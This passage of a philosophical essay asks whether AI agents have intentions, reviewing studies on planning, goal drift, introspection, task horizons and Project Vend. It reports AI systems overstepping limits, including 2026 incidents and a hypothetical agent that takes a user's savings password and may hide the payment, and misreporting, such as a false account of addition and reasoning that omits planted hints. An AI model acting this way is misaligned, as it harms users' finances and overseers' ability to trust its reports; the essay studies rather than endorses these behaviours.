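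Keshet objects to functionalism that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists care about how a system's internal states work together, which may differ between two systems with the same outputs. His conclusion also concerns moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent that can treat its actions as its own and answer for them. Acting doesn't require this, since a cat stalking a bird acts without doing either.

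### Agency as a social relation

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the premise, shared by nearly everyone else in this debate, that agency is a property of an individual. They argue that people ascribe agency to one another, and that whether something counts as an agent can change with the observer and the setting. Samoan grammar, for example, can give overt clues to whether a speaker regards someone as an agent.

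Timaite and Castelle borrow a scheme from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility includes controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability includes being open to praise or blame, and having rights and duties to act and to give reasons. Timaite and Castelle examine six definitions of agents and autonomy from 1990s AI research and find an element of accountability in only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi. They also suspect that companies benefit from calling their products agents, since this could shift blame from the developer to the product.

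On their view, language models are already agents, but only for people who treat them as agents, including researchers who study deception in models. They say that an experimenter who tells a model "you want to achieve X" has assumed much of what she then claims to find. This is a fair warning about any test in which the prompt supplies the goal and the tester then concludes that the model formed the goal itself.

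Accountability is clearly social. California has both granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars to operate, and the way the cars steer needn't have changed in between. Acting doesn't seem to depend on other people in the same way. A castaway who builds a raft acts even though nobody is there to praise or blame her. And if villagers blame a sleepwalker for a broken window, they are mistaken about him, which they couldn't be if treating him as an agent were enough to make him one. Timaite and Castelle could reply that the castaway learned to act among people who held her to account. That may be true of people, but it would be a claim about how she gained the ability to act, not about what acting requires.

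### Which thing would be the agent?

So far "the system" has stood for several different things. When an AI agent arranges the dinner, the agent might be the trained model, the particular conversation in which the task is being done, the character the model presents to the user, or the whole system, including its tools and memory. List says that free will would belong to the choice-making system a computer implements, not to the computer, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain. This rules out the hardware but leaves all four candidates.

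The trained model is a fixed set of numbers used to turn input text into output text, and it may serve thousands of users at once. In Smallville, one language model can supply the decisions of all 25 characters. Suppose one character plans to hold a party on Saturday evening and another plans to spend that evening alone at home. If the model were the agent with both intentions, it would violate Bratman's norm of consistency, but neither character is irrational if each is a separate agent.

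A character such as a helpful assistant has a manner and a set of values that appear in many conversations, and developers work on these deliberately. In an interview excerpted by Daily Nous (2025), Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, describes trying to get Claude to behave as one would ideally want anyone in its position to behave.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that something has no mental states of its own if we can explain everything it does by someone else's beliefs and desires about what it does. This condition excludes marionettes, characters in novels and, on their view, companies, though List counts companies as agents. They think language agents pass, because no designer has beliefs about each particular output. But if the underlying model had beliefs about what the assistant would say, and produced the words for that reason, the assistant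 would be like a character in a novel written by the model. Under the same condition, how people use the system also matters. An AI agent whose user dictates every email is close to a marionette, whereas one that works for three days on a single request isn't.

The candidates also differ in how long an intention could last. Suppose the user makes the request on Monday and the dinner is on Saturday.

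| Candidate | What lasts from Monday to Saturday | Could it intend on Monday to arrange this dinner? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | General tendencies | No, if nothing about this dinner changes the model |
| One conversation | The text so far | Yes, as long as the conversation continues and the request stays in view |
| Character | Manner and values | Only general policies, such as always asking about allergies |
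| Whole system | Notes, bookings and access to tools | Yes, if its notes guide what it does next |

Sven Nyholm has argued that machines that wait for human instructions act only as part of a collaboration that people start and supervise. List compares a system on standby to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant. The comparison works for the whole system, which still has a plan it made on Monday when a message arrives on Thursday, but not for the model alone, which keeps no trace of what it was doing and would have to start again.

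Suppose that on Wednesday the operator replaces the model with a newer one but keeps the notes, and the dinner goes ahead as planned. If the whole system is the agent, its intention has survived the replacement of a major part. If the operator instead keeps the model and deletes the notes, the intention to arrange this dinner is lost, even though the model is unchanged.

The first case is less simple, because a second cook could also take over and finish the dinner from the first cook's notes. We would say that the second cook had adopted the plan, not that the first cook's intention had moved into her. Whether the newer model is more like a replaced part or a second cook depends on how much of the planning the rest of the system does. If the notes contain only "dinner, Saturday, eight people, no nuts", the newer model has to work out nearly everything from scratch, and it resembles the second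 cook. If the notes, calendar and checking software already determine who gets an email and when to look for another caterer, the same system has mostly carried on with its plan.

When a question takes one reply, it makes little practical difference whether we call the conversation or the whole system the agent. When a task lasts a week, the whole system is the better candidate, because only the whole system can store and revise the plan. If someone tests the model without its notes and tools and it can't answer questions about the Saturday booking, they have tested only part of the system that made the booking.

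## What current AI agents show, power by power

Experiments on AI systems usually test one practical power at a time, and many test only the language model, not the whole system. Few experimenters use the vocabulary of the philosophy of action, so deciding which power a result is about takes some interpretation.

### If the outcome were secure anyway

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define what an agent intends by asking what it would do if the outcome were guaranteed regardless of its action. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still want to start the fire even if the car were certain to burn without it.

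In general, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome would make some alternative action just as good for the agent. An agent with several reasons may need more than one guarantee, so the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that is enough. Suppose an AI agent books the caterer Birch instead of Alder. Birch can keep nuts out of the meal, which is worth 6 to the agent, and deliver by seven, which is worth 5, but its higher price lowers the total by 1, so booking Birch is worth 10. Alder can do neither, and booking it is worth 0.

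| What we guarantee if the agent books Alder | Value of booking Alder |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Delivery by seven | 5 |
| No nuts | 6 |
| No nuts and delivery by seven | 11 |
| No nuts, delivery by seven and a blue van | 11 |

Alder becomes as good as Birch only when we guarantee both no nuts and delivery by seven, so the agent intends both. Birch's van happens to be blue, but a guaranteed blue van adds nothing, so the van's colour is a side effect. In symbols, the condition is

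E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with the outcomes in Y as π would have made them]

where π is what the agent does, π̂ is an alternative, U is the value to the agent, and no smaller set than Y would satisfy the inequality. Here it says that 10 ≤ 11.

The full definition also excludes results that would have happened whatever the agent did. A program that recommends films may intend a user to keep watching, but not when he has fallen asleep with the app running.

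Nobody can read the numbers 6 and 5 directly off a language model, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the test, in which the experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always chooses the best available option and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

Ward and colleagues' early results are now mainly of historical interest. In the video game CoinRun, a program had learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so it didn't intend to get the coin. A program that had trained with coins in many places changed its route. Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user had said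 the word, and kept trying if the user said "apple" instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to make the user say "monkey".

These were single conversations, and another of them shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. It is at least as likely that the extra sentence alerted the model to what the instructions were for, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Ward and colleagues discuss both possibilities. An experimenter can usually give a language model a guarantee only by adding text, and that text may also change the model's beliefs or goals.

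The behavioural test is also easy to pass. A thermostat leaves the heater off when the sun warms the room, so under a test as loose as the one for GPT-4, it would count as intending the room to be warm. Passing shows that the behaviour depends on an outcome, which is only part of being settled on that outcome, but failing is more informative, as with the program that ran past its coin.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

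Researchers have to look inside a system to find a state that functions as an intention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", patterns of internal activity that people can often interpret, such as one for the word "rabbit". They used the copy to guess which features affected an answer, then checked by altering those features in the original model.

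The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model tended to end with "habit" and changed the earlier words to lead up to it. When they activated the feature for "green" or "rabbit" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. Altering the same features at other points in the text had no effect on the final word.

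This is good evidence that an internal state can fix an end a few words ahead and shape the means to it, which is one of the roles Bratman gives to intentions. It is weaker evidence that the end was settled, because two candidate words were active at once, as they might be in someone still choosing between them. The experiment did not test whether the plan would resist a reason to reconsider or last longer than a line. The result shows that such planning happens but not how common it is, because the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined and say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

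A later study, *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), found something similar for whole topics. It compared models trained only to predict text with models that had also gone through "post-training", the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Given an open-ended request, the assistants had largely settled on a topic before their first word, while the plain predictors had not. When the researchers started an assistant's reply on a different topic, the assistant became less certain of its next words.

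The earlier topic therefore still had an effect. But a model might have little uncertainty about its topic because it always writes about the same thing, and a person who had settled on a subject would be disrupted but would also try to return to it. It would help to know how strongly the topic persists when there are new reasons to change it.

### Keeping an assigned goal

Arranging a dinner takes days, and an agent has to keep to its goal through many distractions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a goal in a simulated stock market, then pressured them to pursue another. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text that models process) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency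 to copy patterns in the text as it got longer.

If an agent kept buying a share because it was copying the many such purchases in its record, it would resemble the rat that keeps pressing a lever for spoiled food. The successes are harder to interpret because the instruction stayed in the text throughout. They can still count, since an agent can use a written instruction as the shopper uses his list. But it is easier to keep a goal that is always in view than to remember one, and doing either wouldn't show that an agent could give up the goal for a good reason.

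### Proposals for measuring intention

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a single score for such behaviour. Their Functional Intentionality Test rates a system from 0 to 4 on each of five properties: purpose, foresight, volition (starting tasks unprompted), temporal commitment and coherence. The average places the system on one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer human oversight. They estimate that a hypothetical program that drafts contracts with little supervision would average about 3.0, or level 3.

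They haven't yet validated the test or run it on real systems, and the averaging should be reconsidered. A system that scored 0 on coherence and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and also reach level 3. Yet if its steps had no consistent relation to its ends, it probably wouldn't have intentions in Bratman's sense. The five separate scores would be more useful than the average, because a developer could respond to a system with strong commitment and poor foresight by shortening its tasks.

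Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, draw on Davidson to try to measure whether an action comes from beliefs and desires, whether it follows rationally from them, and whether an observer can trace it back to them. They simulate an agent in a T-shaped maze, where it can go left, go right or look for a cue, and may find cheese or get a shock. By changing parts of the agent's model of the maze, they produce versions with no agency, some agency and a lot of agency. They compare these versions using "empowerment", which measures how much the agent's choice of action affects what it expects to observe next. Empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if three actions each lead to a different observation, and zero if all three lead to the same one.

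Empowerment seems closer to Dung's efficacy than to intention. A payment card would let an AI agent bring about many more outcomes without making it any more settled on a plan for dinner. The simulated agent also has separate, labelled parts for beliefs and preferences, and it always minimises the same quantity, so its rationality is built in. Language models have no such labels, so most of the work in assessing them is finding states that count as beliefs or preferences.

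### What models can report about themselves

The man at the pump can say what he is doing and how. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It had correctly answered 95, and it explained that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Inside the model, they found two parallel processes, neither of which matched this explanation. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating human explanations, and learned to do them in a separate process.

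People don't know all their own workings, so it would be unfair to expect the model to know all of its own. It did know that it was adding 36 and 59. A person who can't say how she got an answer can admit it, but the model listed steps it hadn't taken. This is clear evidence that a fluent answer to "How did you do that?" can come from something other than the process it is supposed to describe.

Answers to "Why?" have a similar problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in their questions. The models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. Leaving out the hint gives a false picture of how the model reached its answer, even if the hint caused the answer without being the reason for it, as an advertisement can affect what someone buys.

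Some reports seem to draw on information that an observer lacks. The survey describes work by Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations and a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted more accurately. But it was forecasting its own output, and practical knowledge requires the plan behind that output. Other apparent successes depend on public clues. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that correctly reported its "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Later work found that the reports followed the style of the text the model had just written, not the actual setting, so anyone reading the text could have made the same guess.

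### "Did you mean to say that?"

In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to rule out such guesses by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about the change. He calls the method *concept injection* in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The experimenter records the activity that a word such as "bread" produces in the model, then adds that pattern while the model is doing something else and asks whether it notices an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the strength and location that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never reported an injected thought.

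A model that notices an injected concept is detecting interference, which is a kind of self-monitoring but not knowledge of what it is doing. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to showing such knowledge. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its internal activity before the word appeared, it was more likely to say it had intended the word. Injecting the concept after the word didn't have a similar effect.

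So the model's answer depended partly on its internal state before it "spoke", as expected if the model was checking the word against a plan. This is the best evidence so far for the kind of report in which a model states its plan instead of reading a log. But the model accepted a word that the experimenter had chosen, then made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. It was also answering a question about the past, while Anscombe was interested in the practical knowledge a person has while still acting.

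Researchers disagree about what the injection experiments measure. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that "my activity was altered" and "my state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. They added a condition in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, two freely available models, detected real injections about as well as the Claude models had, but they also reported injections when only the prompt was odd. The models still couldn't reliably tell an injection from an odd prompt when "altered prompt" was offered as a third answer.

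Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be reacting to anything strange. They compare this to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too high. The message could be accurate without representing the model's state as such. Their criticism seems right for the models they tested, but they couldn't test the Claude model from the original experiments, and they don't claim that language models can't introspect.

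Other follow-ups fit a mixed verdict:

- *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, argues that models can detect that something is wrong without reliably knowing which concept is involved.
- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also treats detecting and naming a concept as separable. It cites a study in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, and correct naming of new concepts to 71.2%, with no false alarms.
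- *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in several freely available models, but giving Llama-70B a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.
- *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified components that affect whether a model reports an alteration and where it locates it. The study takes this to support a functional kind of self-monitoring.

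Training and wording greatly affect these rates, which is a reason not to treat any single rate as a measure of what language models in general can do.

A model can also recognise its own work without reporting that it does. G. and Lindsey measured how uncertain models were about the next token. For Llama-3.1-70B, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, which is close to certainty, and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens. Web text and chat differ in many ways, so they also had five models read one another's answers to the same questions. Each model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The effect was nearly absent in models with about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and largest in those with about seventy billion.

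This effect may be similar to a person recognising her own handwriting without remembering what she meant to write. G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. They also found that a model relies on a different mechanism when it explicitly reports that somebody else wrote part of its reply. This separation matters because, on Anscombe's view, the understanding that guides an action and the answer to "What are you doing?" should have the same source.

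### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of competence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and estimates how the agents' chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

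Half the time is a low standard for many purposes. When METR first announced its result for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. If the agent had faced the same risk of failure in every minute of work, the two would have been much closer, because

0.5^(93/289) ≈ 0.80

so an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 93. The much lower figure suggests that length wasn't the only thing that made tasks hard. The agent failed at some short tasks and finished some long ones, so its control varied with the kind of task, as it did for the caterer-booking agent that couldn't handle a new form.

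These numbers are already old. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. This progress is evidence of competence, since luck can't explain repeatedly completing hours of varied programming. But METR's tasks have clear instructions and definite standards of success, which a dinner for eight often lacks.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. That figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how often the agents failed outright.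 It also doesn't distinguish rescuing a failing project from answering a sensible question. Asking for help can itself be a competent choice, as when the cook asks a guest about her allergy.

Open-ended research leaves more for the agent to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

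Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be harsh judges of work on questions they have already answered. The cases are still informative, because the agents could carry out the work but didn't produce research that experts on the question would accept. Shepherd's basketball player lacks skill in a similar way, since he makes exactly the moves he intends but they are the wrong ones.

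### Running a shop

Running a shop takes most of the practical powers at once. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had AI agents run a simulated vending machine over very long periods. Even with the better models, some runs collapsed after the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. The collapses didn't usually coincide with the model's context window filling up, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

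Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes a test with real goods and customers, run with the company Andon Labs that spring. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices, write to customers, and ask people to restock the shelves. It found suppliers for unusual requests and refused harmful ones. But it failed to take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, and it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money.

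An employee asked Claudius why it gave staff a discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this made little sense and announced a plan to stop, but it was offering discounts again within days. If the announcement expressed an intention, the intention didn't control what Claudius did, and control over conduct is the first thing Bratman expects of an intention. Claudius also told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It has no body, so this was a basic failure of self-knowledge.

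Anthropic fixed much of this. According to the company's report on the second phase (December 2025), Claudius had newer models, a customer database, better information about its costs, and a procedure requiring it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became rare. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less because it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents also favored a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, until an employee pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

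The checking procedure corresponds to the cook's habit of reading labels, and if the whole system is the agent, the repaired shop was a more competent agent than the first one. But people designed the repairs. Ryle would expect someone who knows how to run a shop to notice that they kept making the same kind of mistake and work out a procedure to stop it, and Claudius didn't do this. The models and tools also both changed between the two phases, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

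### Doing more than the task allowed

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded the scope people had given them. They may have lacked a practical power, or they may have had the usual powers but pursued one end too single-mindedly.

Suppose the AI agent arranging the dinner may spend only what is in the dinner account. The money runs out, so the agent finds the password to the user's savings and pays the deposit from there. It has kept pursuing its goal and found another way to achieve it, which both count in favour of agency. But for a planner of the kind Bratman describes, "spend only the dinner money" is already part of the plan, and should have ruled out using the savings before the agent began to compare ways of paying.

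Experimenters could find out what went wrong by reminding the agent of the limit. If it then stops, it had probably lost track of the limit or failed to see that it applied. If it looks for a way round the reminder, or hides the payment, it has understood the limit and treated it as an obstacle. In that case it may have no other end, such as keeping the user's trust, that could count against finishing the dinner. It would then lack a power on any list that includes weighing ends against each other.

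Overstepping a limit counts against a system's competence. An agent asked to arrange a dinner within the account has failed at the task if it empties the savings, even if the dinner is good. But overstepping a limit doesn't always indicate a missing power, since an embezzler can weigh his ends well and still take the money. It also isn't evidence against agency, because people who ignore limits in pursuit of a goal are agents too.

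### The evidence for each power

The table shows the strongest results on each side. Some come from systems that newer ones have overtaken, so they show what is possible or what can go wrong, but not how often either happens now.

| Power | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it | What the evidence cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settling on an end that guides conduct | A planned rhyme shapes the line before it (Lindsey and colleagues) | Two candidate words are active at once, and the plan covers one line | Whether such a state resists reconsideration or lasts for days |
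| Keeping an end | Near-perfect adherence over 100,000 tokens (Arike and colleagues) | Every model drifted to some extent, and Claudius brought back its discounts | Whether the agent would keep the goal if the instruction were out of sight |
| Choosing means | Agents did all the engineering for two research projects (Kirgis and colleagues) | The original researchers rejected both results | Whether better judgement or better instructions would have helped |
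| Knowing what one is doing | Answers to "Did you mean to say that?" depend on an earlier internal state (Lindsey) | A false account of addition (Lindsey and colleagues), and reports that may track mere oddity (Singh and colleagues) | Whether reports during a long task come from the plan that produces the behaviour |
| Carrying out a plan reliably | A 50% horizon of at least 16 hours (METR) | A much shorter 80% horizon in the 2025 result, and human help in over half of OpenAI's longer successes | Reliability on tasks without clear instructions or standards |
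| Correcting course | Losses became rare in the second phase of Project Vend | People designed the repairs, and a person had to stop the onion contract | How much of the improvement came from the model and how much from its tools |
| Weighing ends and giving one up | GPT-4 refused the C-4 translation, if it was weighing help against harm (Ward and colleagues) | Agents exceeded their scope in 2026 | Whether an agent had no competing end or had one and overrode it |
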